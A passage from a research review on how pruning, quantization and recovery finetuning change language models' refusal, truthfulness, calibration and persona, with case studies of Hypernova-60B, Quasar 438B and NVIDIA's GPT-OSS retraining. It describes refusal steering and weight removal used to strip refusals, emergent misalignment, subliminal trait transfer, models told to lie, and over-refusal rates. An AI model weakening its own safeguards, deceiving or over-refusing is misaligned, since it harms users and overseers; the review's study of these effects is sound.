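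Healed models pose a further problem because the classifiers were fitted to the original model. Chhabra and Khalili found that pruning can turn the refusal direction far from where it was, so the classifiers' boundary may no longer lie in the right place. It should fit better if the model has only been quantized.

Abro and Tahir's repair needs no prompts. It subtracts the weights before finetuning from the weights after it, splits the difference into components by size, and keeps only the large ones, on the theory that these carry the new task and the many small ones are noise. The repair corrected both increases and decreases in refusal. On Qwen trained with WikiQA, it reduced over-refusal from 15.6% to 4.0% and returned refusal of harmful prompts from 100% to the original 97%. On Llama trained with Winogrande, it raised refusal from 75.5% to 84.0%, still below the original 88.0%. It overcorrected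 once, lowering refusal in the Qwen model trained on medical questions from 99.5% to 91.5%, below the original 95.0%.

This method would be of limited use in healing because it moves a model back towards the weights it had before training. For a pruned model, those are the weights of the damaged version, which had already lost much of its refusal.

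## Do honesty and persona change as well?

Honesty and persona probably change as well, but researchers have measured them much less than refusal. Almost all published honesty results for healed models are scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Researchers have measured persona only indirectly, by how closely a healed model's wording follows the original's. Dhoka and colleagues, who ran the cleanest refusal experiment, tracked six abilities in their healed models, but not truthfulness or persona. They list calibration error as a secondary measure but give no values for it in their main results.

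Some of the remaining evidence comes from models that were compressed but not healed, and it shows the damage that healing starts from. The rest comes from models that were finetuned but never compressed, and it shows what further training can do to an intact model. Neither shows the effect of finetuning a compressed model, so the few results on healed models deserve the most weight, even though they are weak.

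### Truthfulness scores before and after healing

Thangarasa, Venkatesh and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Data Distillation for Recovering Quality in Pruned Large Language Models*, tested the same models before and after healing. They removed between two and ten of the 32 layers from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Mistral 7B Instruct, then finetuned each pruned model on 50,000 mathematics problems. One run used the dataset's own solutions, and another used the original model's rewrites of them, except where a rewrite changed the final answer. The table shows the TruthfulQA scores. The original Llama scored 54.0 and the original Mistral 59.7.

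| Layers removed | Llama, pruned only | Llama, dataset's solutions | Llama, rewritten solutions | Mistral, pruned only | Mistral, dataset's solutions | Mistral, rewritten solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 53.2 | 51.8 | 50.2 | 58.6 | 53.7 | unusable |
| 4 | 52.4 | 49.4 | 50.6 | 57.4 | 53.2 | 53.3 |
| 6 | 53.6 | 50.8 | 53.1 | 55.9 | 51.9 | 52.3 |
| 8 | 56.1 | 54.7 | 53.3 | 58.1 | 52.7 | 53.6 |
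| 10 | 55.1 | 51.5 | 53.5 | 58.7 | 52.1 | 51.6 |

Healing lowered the TruthfulQA score in all 19 usable comparisons, by 0.5 to 3.6 points on Llama and 3.6 to 7.1 on Mistral. One other Mistral result is unusable because the published row repeats a Llama row, apparently by mistake. The same training restored a lot of ordinary ability. With six layers removed, for example, Llama solved 1.3% of school mathematics problems before healing and 66.6% after healing on solutions rewritten by the original model. The rewriting did little for truthfulness, giving the better TruthfulQA score in only six of nine pairs. The 19 comparisons share two original models and one dataset, so they are much weaker evidence than 19 independent results.

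It is also unclear what the score measures in a damaged model. Thangarasa and colleagues used the tests of a leaderboard that scores TruthfulQA with MC2, the share of probability that a model gives to the true options among those listed. Suppose a model gives two true options 0.25 and 0.10, and two false ones 0.60 and 0.05, for a score of 0.35. If damage makes the model less sure, the four numbers might become 0.26, 0.22, 0.30 and 0.22. The score rises to 0.48, although the model still prefers the same false answer.

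Martra (2025), in *Fragile Knowledge, Robust Instruction-Following*, found this pattern in pruned base models without healing. Narrowing the layers of Llama-3.2-1B raised MC2 from 0.377 to 0.466 while knowledge scores fell. MC1, a stricter measure based only on whether the single correct option ranks first, rose only from 0.234 to 0.238. Martra concludes that the MC2 rise is mainly a scoring effect and that MC2 is unreliable on its own for compressed models.

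Flattened probabilities may therefore have raised some of the pruned scores in the table, and part of the drop after healing may only reverse that increase. But flattening pulls every score towards that of a model that spreads its probability evenly. This can raise a score of 0.377, but it doesn't easily explain why the pruned Mistral models stayed near 58. More likely, the scores dropped because training on mathematics changed which answers the models preferred. Many of the true options in TruthfulQA are cautious, such as a statement that nobody knows, and worked mathematics solutions almost never hedge.

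An earlier study, *Beyond Perplexity* (Xu, Gupta and colleagues, 2024), appears to show a much larger loss. The researchers pruned half the weights of the base model Llama 2 7B and then finetuned it on a large instruction dataset. They also finetuned an intact copy on the same data, then quantized or pruned it. The models wrote their own answers to the TruthfulQA questions, and a trained classifier judged them.

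| Version | TruthfulQA | Exam questions (MMLU) | Conversation, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finetuned, not compressed | 57.7 | 48.8 | 5.93 |
| Finetuned, then quantized | 55.3 to 57.8 | 41.5 to 46.7 | 3.43 to 5.81 |
| Pruned, then finetuned | 35.5 to 42.0 | 38.1 to 41.5 | 5.03 to 5.25 |
| Finetuned, then pruned | 29.7 to 57.5 | 28.2 to 39.6 | 2.14 to 4.12 |

Finetuning after pruning brought conversation quality to at least 85% of the uncompressed model's score, but truthfulness to only 62 to 73%. Such a model would sound competent while repeating more misconceptions than the uncompressed one. However, these runs started from a base model, so the finetuning was the model's first instruction training and did not restore earlier alignment.

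The size of the gap is also doubtful. The uncompressed model in the table is the researchers' own reproduction of Tülu 2 7B, a public model. Elsewhere in the paper, they report a TruthfulQA score of 32.3 for the public version, 25 points below the reproduction and lower than every model they finetuned after pruning. If two uncompressed models from the same recipe can differ this much, the drop from 57.7 to about 38 cannot safely be attributed to pruning.

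*Benchmarking Trustworthiness of SLMs* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a newer comparison, does not measure truthfulness. It uses only the ethics, privacy, robustness and fairness parts of a benchmark suite that also covers truthfulness. Four-bit quantization changed the average score across these four areas by less than five points on every model tested, while pruning lowered Llama 3.1 8B's average from 59.5% to between 53.8% and 57.7%. Some individual scores changed much more than the average. One pruned Llama fell from 81.3% to 59.6% on ethics but doubled its fairness score from 36.0% to 72.0%, perhaps because a damaged model expresses fewer consistent preferences of any kind.

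Lin and colleagues also trained a small Qwen model on Alpaca with a larger Qwen as teacher, and all four scores rose slightly. This is only weak evidence that distillation can heal compressed models, because the student had not been compressed and they did not also train it on the same data without the teacher.

### Lost knowledge, changed format or lost honesty

A wrong answer from a healed model can have three quite different causes, and a benchmark usually counts them all alike.

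When asked which country the city of Jilin is in, the original model answers China and the healed model answers Japan. Pruning may have removed this fact, and probably did if the healed model gives the same wrong answer however the question is phrased. In that case, the error is a loss of knowledge rather than dishonesty.

Healing may also have changed the form of the answer. If a test asks for the letter of the correct option and the healed model writes a sentence ending "so the city is in China", a program that looks only for a letter marks this wrong. Format can also inflate a healed model's relative score. When Dhoka and colleagues healed Llama-3.2-1B, one version scored twice as high as the original on producing structured output, because the original had handled the required format poorly. That result doesn't show that healing doubled the model's underlying ability.

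A model loses honesty when it still has the relevant knowledge but answers as if it did not. Suppose someone asks who won the Nobel Prize in Mathematics in 1987. The original model replies that there is no such prize. The healed model names a mathematician, but when asked directly whether a Nobel Prize in Mathematics exists, it correctly says no. The second answer shows that the healed model has not lost the fact.

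Researchers can also look for retained knowledge inside the model by training a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell true statements from false ones using the model's internal signals. *Quantized but Deceptive?* (Fu, Long and colleagues, 2025) did this for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct in 16 bits and in 4 bits, under prompts that told the model either to be honest or to lie. The probes were nearly perfect in the upper layers for both versions, whatever the prompt. The instruction to lie often produced false answers from both quantized and 16-bit models, so those answers aren't evidence that quantized models are more deceptive than the originals.

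Their ordinary accuracy results show the same pattern. On simple true-or-false statements, the 16-bit Llama was right 97.2% of the time, the two 4-bit versions 95.1% and 96.8%, and two 2-bit versions 85.1% and 68.5%. Larger models lost less accuracy, with a 2-bit version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 dropping by less than a percentage point.

Pruning does more internal damage. In *Pruning Weights but Not Truth* (2025), the same group, Fu, Li and colleagues, removed half the weights of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and found that probes separated true from false statements less accurately on every set they tried. The separation was much weaker still at 65% pruning. Adjusting how much to prune from each layer preserved more of the separation, and probes on the adjusted model reached 88% accuracy with half the weights removed. None of these models was healed. If a model's internal signals for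 truth are already blurred when healing starts, some of its later false answers will reflect missing knowledge, which training it to speak honestly cannot restore.

### Admitting ignorance

Finetuning can teach an uncompressed model to stop saying "I don't know". Nearly every question in a question-and-answer dataset has an answer, so the training rewards answering. The effect seems to be worse when the answers contain facts the model did not already know, because it then learns to state things it has no basis for. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026), which tests truthfulness, hallucination and stated confidence on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, reports that factuality suffered most in the setting that taught new knowledge.

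A healing corpus can easily contain such facts, and compression makes this more likely. Alpaca may mention a minor historical event that the original model knew about but the pruned model does not. Training then pushes the pruned model to assert it anyway. This is an inference, since nobody has compared healing on facts the model retained after pruning with healing on facts it lost.

*Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that finetuning makes a model worse at admitting ignorance but leaves its ability to recognise that ignorance intact. The researchers finetuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on factual questions and tested it on questions with false premises. It declined to answer much less often than before finetuning. Yet probes could still tell answerable from unanswerable questions in every layer, and probes fitted before finetuning still worked afterwards.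 When the researchers trained the model on examples of admitting ignorance, its honesty score rebounded within 60 weight updates. This closely resembles the account of refusal in which a model still recognises a harmful request but no longer refuses it.

The rebound is less impressive than it looks. The honesty score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall in spotting unanswerable questions. On a test where half the questions are unanswerable, a model that declines every question has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, which gives

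F1 = 2 × 0.5 × 1 / (0.5 + 1) = 0.667

One repair method that Shi and colleagues tested, which mixes stored examples into the training, scored 67.1, 67.0 and 66.9 on three of the tests. A model that declined every question would score almost exactly the same. The repaired model declined unanswerable questions only 1 to 7 points more often than answerable ones. The method that produced the quick rebound also raised F1 on questions about invented concepts from 35.5 to 68.3, but the gap between how often the model declined unanswerable and answerable questions shrank from 13.8 to 8.9 points. A model can therefore regain its honesty score by declining questions indiscriminately, just as a quick repair of refusal can produce over-refusal.

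The researchers' own method did better on that test, widening the gap to 35.8 points, but on false premises the gap narrowed from 23.3 to 17.6 points. The method identifies neurons that matter for honesty but little for the new task, restores the most altered ones to their earlier values, and makes a small correction so that they work with the rest.

The closest result on a compressed and retrained model comes from the quantization study by Fu and colleagues. Their 2-bit versions of Llama 3.1 8B had undergone PV-tuning, which trains the quantized weights further. GPT-4o judged each written answer to TruthfulQA once for truth and once for informativeness. An answer such as "I have no comment" counts as true but uninformative.

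| Version of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Truthful answers | Informative answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 16 bits | 60.1% | 27.5% |
| AWQ, 4 bits, no training | 59.6% | 23.3% |
| GPTQ, 4 bits, no training | 59.2% | 23.7% |
| 2 bits with PV-tuning, first format | 59.7% | 44.2% |
| 2 bits with PV-tuning, second format | 56.2% | 29.1% |

The first 2-bit model was as truthful as the original but gave informative answers far more often. A truthfulness score alone would not have shown this change. PV-tuning may not be the cause, since the second format also went through it and changed little. The study also has no 2-bit version of the same model without PV-tuning for comparison.

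### Calibration

No study discussed here reports calibration before and after healing, but some training losses could make a model overconfident. Suppose the original model gives its top answer a probability of 0.7 on a certain type of question and is right 70% of the time, so it is perfectly calibrated on those questions. Now suppose the pruned model is healed on the original's most likely answers. Cross-entropy keeps pushing the pruned model's confidence in those answers upwards because the training labels give them a probability of 1. If its confidence reached 0.95 and its accuracy stayed at 70%, it would be overconfident by 25 percentage points.

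Distillation on the original model's probabilities sets the target at 0.7 instead, so it should preserve calibration better if the student is still as accurate as the original. Pruned students are often less accurate. If a student has lost knowledge and its accuracy has dropped to 50%, copying the original's confidence of 0.7 makes it overconfident by 20 points.

Wang (2026) argues in *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* that a student that matches its teacher on the main benchmark may still differ on anything the benchmark does not test. Wang lists calibration and knowing when not to answer among the common losses. A model that keeps its teacher's answering style without its uncertainty is harder to trust, even though it is easier to deploy. Wang also notes that some differences are improvements, since the teacher can be overconfident or refuse too much.

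### Whose manner does the model learn?

Recovery finetuning may affect a model's writing style more than its refusals. Most training corpora contain few refusals, but every answer in them has a length, tone and layout, so every example trains the model's style.

Recovery finetuning can directly change the length of a model's answers. A model ends its answer by producing an end marker, and cross-entropy training adjusts the probability of that marker as it does for any other token. If the chance of stopping after each sentence is 0.1, answers average ten sentences. Finetuning on a corpus of short answers that raises the chance to 0.2 cuts the average to five. This can happen without anyone intending it, and multiple-choice benchmarks cannot detect it.

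The direction of the persona shift should therefore depend on who or what wrote the answers. The effects in the table are expected from the training losses and have not been tested on healed models.

| Source of the healing answers | Manner in the training target | Expected change |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | Its own tone, length and self-description | Back towards the original |
| Another model | The other model's | Towards the other model, possibly including its name |
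| Human writers | Many different manners | Towards a blend, with less of an assistant's voice |
| Web pages | Few replies to anyone | No direct lesson, but possible forgetting |

Thangarasa and colleagues provide some indirect support for the first row. They compared the mathematics answers of healed and original models using numerical summaries of meaning. Models healed on solutions the original had rewritten gave answers closer to the original's, with less variation, than models healed on the dataset's own solutions.

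They also tested pruned models as drafting aids for Llama 3.1 70B. The small model proposes six tokens at a time, and the large one accepts those before the first that it would not have generated itself. On conversation prompts, the intact 8B model averaged 5.0 accepted tokens. Removing ten layers reduced the average to 1.6, and healing on mathematics and Alpaca answers rewritten by the original model raised it to 3.2. Healing thus brought the small model's word choices part of the way back to those of its model family. This measures general resemblance, and a model could score well while being noticeably colder or more flattering than the original.

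Stated identity is a special case because so few prompts ask about it. A corpus of 25,000 answers might include only a handful in which the model says who made it. If another company's model wrote those few answers, the healed model may learn to give the wrong maker's name. A handful can matter a lot, since ten examples of an obedient identity were enough to break refusal in Chen and colleagues' experiments. A model can also stop giving its correct name without any training, because some developers state the name in a default system prompt, and a republished version with a different chat format may leave that prompt out.

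Flattery is harder to predict. General instruction data contains few prompts in which the user states an opinion and hopes for agreement, so training on it neither reinforces nor corrects flattery directly. Recovery finetuning could make a model flatter less than the original if the flattery came from a late stage of training that the finetuning partly undoes. Distillation from the original would preserve the flattery along with the model's other behavior.

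Persona vectors offer a way to measure such shifts. Researchers prompt a model to show a trait, prompt it again to suppress the trait, and subtract the average internal signals:

v = average signal with the trait − average signal without it

The trait vector v is constructed in the same way as the refusal direction. If h₀ is the model's average signal on ordinary prompts before finetuning and h₁ is the average afterwards, then (h₁ − h₀) · v / ‖v‖ measures how far the model has moved towards the trait. *Where is the Mind?* (2026), a philosophical paper that reviews experiments from 2025, reports that these vectors predict the personality changes from narrow finetuning, and that adding or subtracting them can cause or suppress those changes.

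*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that vectors extracted from early pretraining checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B still steered the finished instruction model. The paper concludes that pretraining sets the persona and later training "only tunes its volume", with most of the suppression happening during preference training. If so, unwanted traits remain available in an aligned model, and healing could bring one out just by weakening its suppression. But steering with a vector shows only that it can influence behaviour, not that the model normally uses it.

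The original model's vectors should still work on a quantized model, but they may have rotated in a pruned one, as the refusal direction did. Anyone using this method on a healed model should therefore extract the vectors again.

### Subliminal learning and emergent misalignment

Two striking findings from 2025 mark the outer limits of what training data can do to a persona. Neither involved compressed models.

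In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a teacher model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered out anything related to the trait and finetuned a student model on the rest. The student acquired the trait too, but generally only when it came from the same starting model as the teacher.

Healing with the original as teacher comes close to meeting this condition, and here the effect is mostly welcome. Suppose compression has changed the weights by a small amount e. The student's outputs on any text then differ from the teacher's by roughly Je, where J describes how the outputs respond to small weight changes. If training minimises half the squared difference, one step of size η changes the weights by −ηJᵀJe. The part of this step that points back towards the original weights is proportional to

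(−e) · (−ηJᵀJe) = η‖Je‖²

which is never negative. To this approximation, distillation on any text moves the student towards the original or leaves it where it is. That would help explain why NVIDIA's quantized model survived distillation even on random tokens, and why a teacher might preserve traits that the corpus never mentions.

The approximation has limits because real training takes many steps, and Tu and colleagues found that distillation left a quantized model's internal signals less like the original's than plain rounding did. Deleting layers is also a large change, and nobody has tested whether subliminal learning works when the student has lost a quarter of its layers. A teacher is risky when it is a modified relative of the original, such as an "uncensored" version or the product of an earlier healing run, because its altered traits could pass to the student through data that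 look harmless. An unrelated teacher, such as Gemma for a pruned Llama, is unlikely to pass on traits this way, though the student would still copy any traits visible in the text.

Emergent misalignment requires worse data. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), who named it, finetuned models on about 6,000 coding answers that contained undisclosed security flaws. The models then gave hostile or deceptive answers to unrelated questions. The same code did not have this effect when the prompts said that the user wanted insecure code for a class. *Where is the Mind?* uses persona vectors to explain the result, arguing that moving the whole model towards a malicious persona lowers the training loss faster than learning the narrow habit of writing flawed code.

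A generic healing corpus doesn't meet these conditions. Its answers cover many topics and are mostly meant to help, and the errors in a dataset like Alpaca are scattered and share no common intent. A narrow corpus of harmful or deliberately wrong answers could meet them, whatever the person healing the model intended. The same explanation suggests a milder effect for ordinary data. If training favours whatever broad trait makes all the answers more likely at once, then a corpus of uniformly brief, confident and compliant answers should strengthen those traits in the model on other topics too.

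## What do publicly released compressed models show?

Companies usually release healed models with many benchmark scores but no refusal rates. Quasar, a coding model from the Spanish company Multiverse Computing, is a partial exception, but the company changed several things at once, so its figures don't isolate the effect of healing. Dhoka and colleagues tested refusal in the original, pruned and healed versions of their small models, but none of the releases discussed here has a full set of such tests. The releases still matter because they are much larger than those models and people use them for real work.

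### Hypernova-60B

Multiverse Computing has published at least three editions of Hypernova-60B, its half-size version of GPT-OSS 120B, in January, February and May 2026. The paper by Ryskulov and colleagues describes the healing method behind the May edition.

Their healing corpus mixes two public collections, NVIDIA's Nemotron data and SmolTalk 2, and covers general topics, science, coding, mathematics, reasoning and safety. They report neither the share of safety examples nor the proportion of those that call for a refusal, and both could matter a great deal. The pruned Qwen model that Dhoka and colleagues healed without safety data still answered half of the unsafe prompts.

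GPT-OSS itself was the teacher, which gives some reason to expect that Hypernova still refuses, but none of the paper's nine benchmarks tests refusal.

The paper's scores are not for the published weights, which Multiverse trained further before release. On Aider, a coding test, the paper's 4-bit model scored 40.9 and the released one 34.2, although the two tests may have used different settings. Seemingly minor training choices can also have large effects. In a side experiment, the researchers ran quantization-aware training eleven times from the same checkpoint on the same data, varying settings such as the learning rate and the software that spreads the work across machines. Scores on a set of graduate-level science questions ranged from 58.6 to 73.7. Refusal could vary between such runs too, in which case a safety test of one version would be weak evidence about another.

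The model card for the May edition, Multiverse Computing's *HyperNova 60B 2605*, lists eleven benchmarks, all of which measure capability. Its section on safety and limitations advises users to check tool outputs, keep a human involved in critical uses and run their own evaluations, but it contains no test results. The table of contents lists a section on training and finetuning, but the card doesn't include one.

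Earlier cards are no more informative about refusal, though one describes the model in more detail. In the February card, *HyperNova 60B 2602*, Multiverse Computing wrote that the model "may include additional fine-tuning" for tool calling and warned that compression may affect some behaviours. The May card omits both statements and still gives 26 February as the release date, although the company's announcement, *Introducing HyperNova 60B 2605* (2026), is dated 6 May. The January card, *HyperNova-60B* (2026), has only a general statement that the company did some testing and that no testing can cover every situation.

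The February card does include one result that bears on honesty. Multiverse reported scores on AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions that a model may decline to answer. The test's index counts a correct answer as +1, a wrong one as −1 and a declined one as 0, then scales the average to between −100 and 100. The percentage of wrong answers is therefore the percentage of correct ones minus the index. GPT-OSS 120B answered 21% of questions correctly and had an index of −36, so it answered 57% wrongly. Hypernova answered 15% correctly and had an index of −41, so it answered 56% wrongly.

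| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined or partly correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 21% | 57% | 22% |
| Hypernova-60B, February edition | 15% | 56% | 29% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 16% | 56% | 28% |

Hypernova knew fewer facts than the original but did not give more wrong answers. When it failed to answer a question correctly, it gave a wrong answer 66% of the time, compared with 72% for the original. Compression and healing together seem to have reduced the model's knowledge without making it more likely to answer wrongly instead of declining, and its results came to resemble those of OpenAI's own smaller model. The published figures are rounded. There is also no result for the pruned model before healing, so healing alone could have increased or decreased the tendency to decline. The May card omits this test.

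Multiverse's researchers have tested refusal in an uncompressed model. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation. The average share of unsafe answers on three general safety tests fell from 26.3% to 0.1%, but refusal of the harmless prompts in XSTest rose from 2% to 74%. The researchers conclude that developers should measure both unsafe answers and refusals of harmless prompts. Four of them also co-wrote the Hypernova paper.

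They also added harmless prompts with compliant answers to limit over-refusal. The model refused 15.2% of XSTest's harmless prompts when those answers came from an outside dataset, but only 5.2% when they were the model's own answers to prompts from the same source. This is another reason to let the original model write the answers in a healing corpus.

### Quasar 1.0 and 1.1

Multiverse offers Quasar 438B, a compressed version of the Chinese company Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.2, as an online service. Artificial Analysis' benchmarking page *Quasar 438B (Max, Based on GLM-5.2)* lists the model as proprietary and Multiverse as its only provider. Outsiders can query the model, but they cannot examine its weights or run them without whatever Multiverse adds to the service.

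Multiverse launched version 1.0 on 2 September 2026. The launch post, Multiverse Computing's *Introducing Quasar 438B* (2026), reports capability scores and response times but mentions neither GLM-5.2 nor any safety test. The headline score is an average over nine tests, including AA-Omniscience, but the post gives no separate result for that test.

Multiverse Computing's second post, *Inside Quasar 438B* (2026), came out the next day and names GLM-5.2 as the base model. The company says it kept the experts most relevant to coding and to agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. It then healed the model to recover and sharpen those abilities, without trying to restore general performance, and used quantization-aware techniques to produce the 8-bit version it serves. Each layer kept 148 experts out of an original 265, according to this post, or 256, according to a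 later one. Multiverse therefore removed over 40% of them on either count.

Version 1.1 came out on 15 September. According to Multiverse Computing's *Quasar 1.1 438B, the first AI model using quantum-generated data*, the company healed the model again on broader data, tuned it to give shorter answers and added a method for reducing political refusals. The post gives these refusal rates, with the harmful prompts taken from JailbreakBench, a public test set.

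| Prompts refused | GLM-5.2 | Quasar 1.0 | Quasar 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politically sensitive | 71.18% | 63.75% | 41.00% |
| Harmful | Not reported | 92% | 93% |

Political refusals fell by about 7 points between GLM-5.2 and version 1.0, although Multiverse reports no attempt to reduce them at that stage. The company writes that compression does not change these restrictions, but some step between the two models apparently did. Those steps included pruning, narrow healing and quantization. Pruning alone lowered refusal in all four models that Dhoka and colleagues tested, and healing on compliant coding answers could have lowered it too. Without a test of the pruned model before healing, it is impossible to tell how much of the drop came from pruning and how much from healing.

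Multiverse deliberately caused the further 23-point drop in version 1.1 with a technique called refusal steering. A language model scores how strongly each answer in a set refuses, and a linear fit finds the direction in the steered model's internal activations that best predicts those scores. When the steered model runs, software shifts its activations along that direction, towards answering, without changing its weights.

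The 41% refusal rate therefore reflects the combined effect of the healed weights and steering. Multiverse reports no test with steering switched off, which would show how much of the drop came from the second round of healing. The company's claim that the inherited restrictions "are gone" is too strong, because the model still refuses two in five political prompts.

Steering seems to have had little effect on how often the model refuses harmful requests. The standard JailbreakBench set contains 100 of them, so the rise from 92% to 93% probably amounts to one extra refusal. This is mildly reassuring about the changes made in version 1.1, but it doesn't show whether pruning and the first healing had already weakened refusal. That would require comparing Quasar's score with GLM-5.2's. The post also doesn't report how often the model refuses harmless prompts that merely sound dangerous.

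The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US government's standards institute, independently tested the 8-bit version of GLM-5.2, but used different prompts. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, even when the testers used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. It answered sensitive biology questions more often than the US models in the comparison, and it refused none of the ten tasks that involved developing working software exploits as an agent. Z.ai published no safeguard results.

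The last of these findings is the most relevant to Quasar, which Multiverse sells mainly for use in coding agents. JailbreakBench consists of direct requests for harmful content, so a score of 93% on it is weak evidence of how a model behaves in long tasks where no single message looks malicious. GLM-5.2 already failed to refuse in that setting, and healing on tool calls and code would not obviously teach a model to refuse. Nobody has published results from the same agent test for Quasar.

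Shorter answers are the closest thing in this release to a measured change of persona. Average output fell by 37.6%, from 3,322.9 to 2,074.3 tokens, across five tests of coding, mathematics, trivia and reasoning. Multiverse measured this after healing, but it had also deliberately tuned the model for brevity, so the drop isn't evidence that healing alone shortens answers. Scores on three other tests rose, which shows that a publisher can change answer length a lot without losing benchmark points.

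Part of the new healing data came from a modified version of Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, in which quantum circuits replaced a sixth of the layers. The choice of source model matters for alignment, though the quantum hardware has no evident bearing on it. A model trained on another model's answers tends to pick up its manner, so Quasar 1.1 may have picked up some of Qwen's as well as GLM's. The post reports no results for tone, flattery or stated identity.

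Multiverse Computing had already combined healing with an intentional change to refusal in July. *GLM 5.1 and Qwen 3.6 27B, Now Uncensored* (2026) describes how the company identified the weights it held responsible for political restrictions, removed them and healed the models. Because the change is in the weights, there is no steering to switch off. Most capability scores for GLM 5.1 stayed within one to three points of the original's. The company writes that protections against harmful requests remain intact, but the announcement gives no refusal rate for such requests. Its internal censorship test mixes jailbreak prompts with politically sensitive and other sensitive prompts, so a single score could hide a loss of refusal on the jailbreak prompts.

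### NVIDIA's training against false refusals

NVIDIA has published a recipe for deliberately changing GPT-OSS 20B's refusals while keeping the model in 4 bits. Like recovery finetuning, the last stage trains a quantized model to undo damage from rounding, but the goal is to preserve the new behaviour rather than the one OpenAI tested.

NVIDIA's *Fine-Tuning gpt-oss for Accuracy and Performance with Quantization Aware Training* describes how to finetune GPT-OSS, which OpenAI released with 4-bit weights. The user converts the weights to 16 bits, finetunes the model on the new task, inserts simulated rounding and finetunes again at a low learning rate. NVIDIA tried this on two tasks: reasoning in languages other than English, and answering the prompts in Amazon's FalseReject dataset, which are harmless but tend to trigger refusals. For example, the original GPT-OSS refused to list five ways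 to make fire, while the finetuned version suggested matches and lighters.

The pass rates at each stage are in NVIDIA's *Fine-tune and deploy gpt-oss MXFP4* (2025).

| Version of GPT-OSS 20B | FalseReject | Other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 4 bits | 30% | 16% |
| Finetuned, 16 bits | 98% | 99% |
| Finetuned, then rounded to 4 bits | 59% | 89% |
| Finetuned, then trained with simulated rounding | 97% | 100% |

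Plain rounding undid 39 of the 68 points that finetuning had gained on FalseReject, but only 10 of the 83 points gained on the language task. Rounding probably reversed these gains because OpenAI's original weights already sat exactly on the 4-bit levels, so a weight that finetuning moved only slightly would round back to its starting value. The change in refusal may have involved smaller weight movements than the change in language, which would make it easier to erase.

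A publisher who finetunes a model, tests its refusal in 16 bits and then releases a rounded version may therefore have tested quite different behaviour from what users get. Rounding erased much of this reduction in over-refusal, and it could also erase a repair that had restored refusal.

Neither of NVIDIA's accounts reports a test on unsafe prompts, which is a serious omission because a model can pass FalseReject by answering everything. In all six of Abro and Tahir's finetuning experiments, refusal of harmful and harmless prompts moved in the same direction. The jump from 30% to 98% could therefore reflect better judgment, a general tendency to comply, or both. NVIDIA writes that the approach improves safety, user experience and usefulness, but the published results don't support the safety claim.

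### Developers who retrain their own models

A developer that compresses its own model still has the data and methods it used to align the original. Meta made use of this in October 2024, when it released quantized versions of its small Llama 3.2 models. For one set, it continued instruction training with simulated rounding, trained LoRA matrices on top and finished with direct preference optimisation. It quantized a second set without finetuning. Meta said it applied the same safety requirements to these models as to the originals. Its published benchmark comparison for the quantized versions covers capability but not refusal rates.

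Apple's 2024 technical report on its foundation models describes a similar repair. Apple quantizes the model that runs on its phones and computers to fewer than four bits per weight on average, then trains a LoRA adapter to recover the lost accuracy. Apple then trains adapters for particular features, such as summarising, starting from the recovery adapter. It demonstrates the recovery with capability tests. Apple also had people rate the model's answers to adversarial prompts, but the report does not compare ratings from before and after recovery.

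Both companies were better placed than an outsider to preserve alignment, and both had reasons to check it internally, but their published results don't show whether recovery finetuning changed refusal.

OpenAI went further with gpt-oss-safeguard, a model it had finetuned but not compressed. OpenAI trained this derivative of GPT-OSS to classify content according to a written policy and recommends against using it for conversation. *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* nonetheless reports safety tests in chat settings, because anyone can download an open model and use it that way. The same reasoning applies to a healed coding model, which people can just as easily use as a general assistant.

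### Compressed files without healing

Many compressed models in public repositories have had no healing, and some hardly work. *Broken on Arrival* (Patodiya, 2026) tested 305 builds from the official library of Ollama, a popular program for running models on one's own computer, and 22 popular files that volunteers had uploaded to Hugging Face. The Ollama builds were all those in 15 model lines that could write code, had an instruction-tuned original and took up at most 8 gigabytes. Each model first attempted 15 short Python tasks. A model went on to a full set of 164 if it failed almost all of these while a higher-precision build of the same model did well.

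Seven of the official builds were practically useless. Six solved none of the 164 tasks, and the seventh solved six. All seven were 2- or 3-bit versions of models with at most four billion parameters. None crashed or refused. One produced random words, and another wrote a fluent introduction and an empty function.

Patodiya then rebuilt five of the seven from the developers' original weights, using plain rounding. Every weight matched the published file, so the failures came from the rounding and not from corrupt files. When Patodiya used a calibration text to work out which weights mattered most, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B went from solving no tasks to solving between 76 and 113 at three of its four failing settings. Yet the smaller 1.5-billion-parameter model in the same family still worked after plain rounding. Since calibration involves no gradient training, these results are about quantization,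 not healing.

The study tests only code, so it has no refusal rates, but it identifies two other explanations that anyone examining a healed release should rule out, the rounding damage just described and the chat format. Two files of a DeepSeek coding model made by volunteers lacked the template that marks where the user's turn ends and the model's begins, and they solved 16 and 18 of the 164 tasks. With the right template, they solved 98 and 101. A missing template could also change refusal, since developers train refusals in their own chat format, and an investigator could easily blame healing for the difference.

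### Finetuned derivatives on Hugging Face

Han and Takahashi provide the broadest view of what outsiders do to open-weight models, though nearly all the models they studied are ordinary finetunes. They collected derivatives labeled "finetune" or "adapter" in the repository, so their sample would not have included a healed model labeled "quantized".

Few publishers describe their training data. Of the 1,298 filtered descriptions of small models, 362 (28%) named the dataset, and only 65 covered the task, training method, dataset and safety. Descriptions of Llama 3.1 8B derivatives mentioned safety slightly more often, in 324 of 2,322 cases (14%). If healed models have similar descriptions, users often cannot find out what the healing corpus contained, let alone whether it included refusals.

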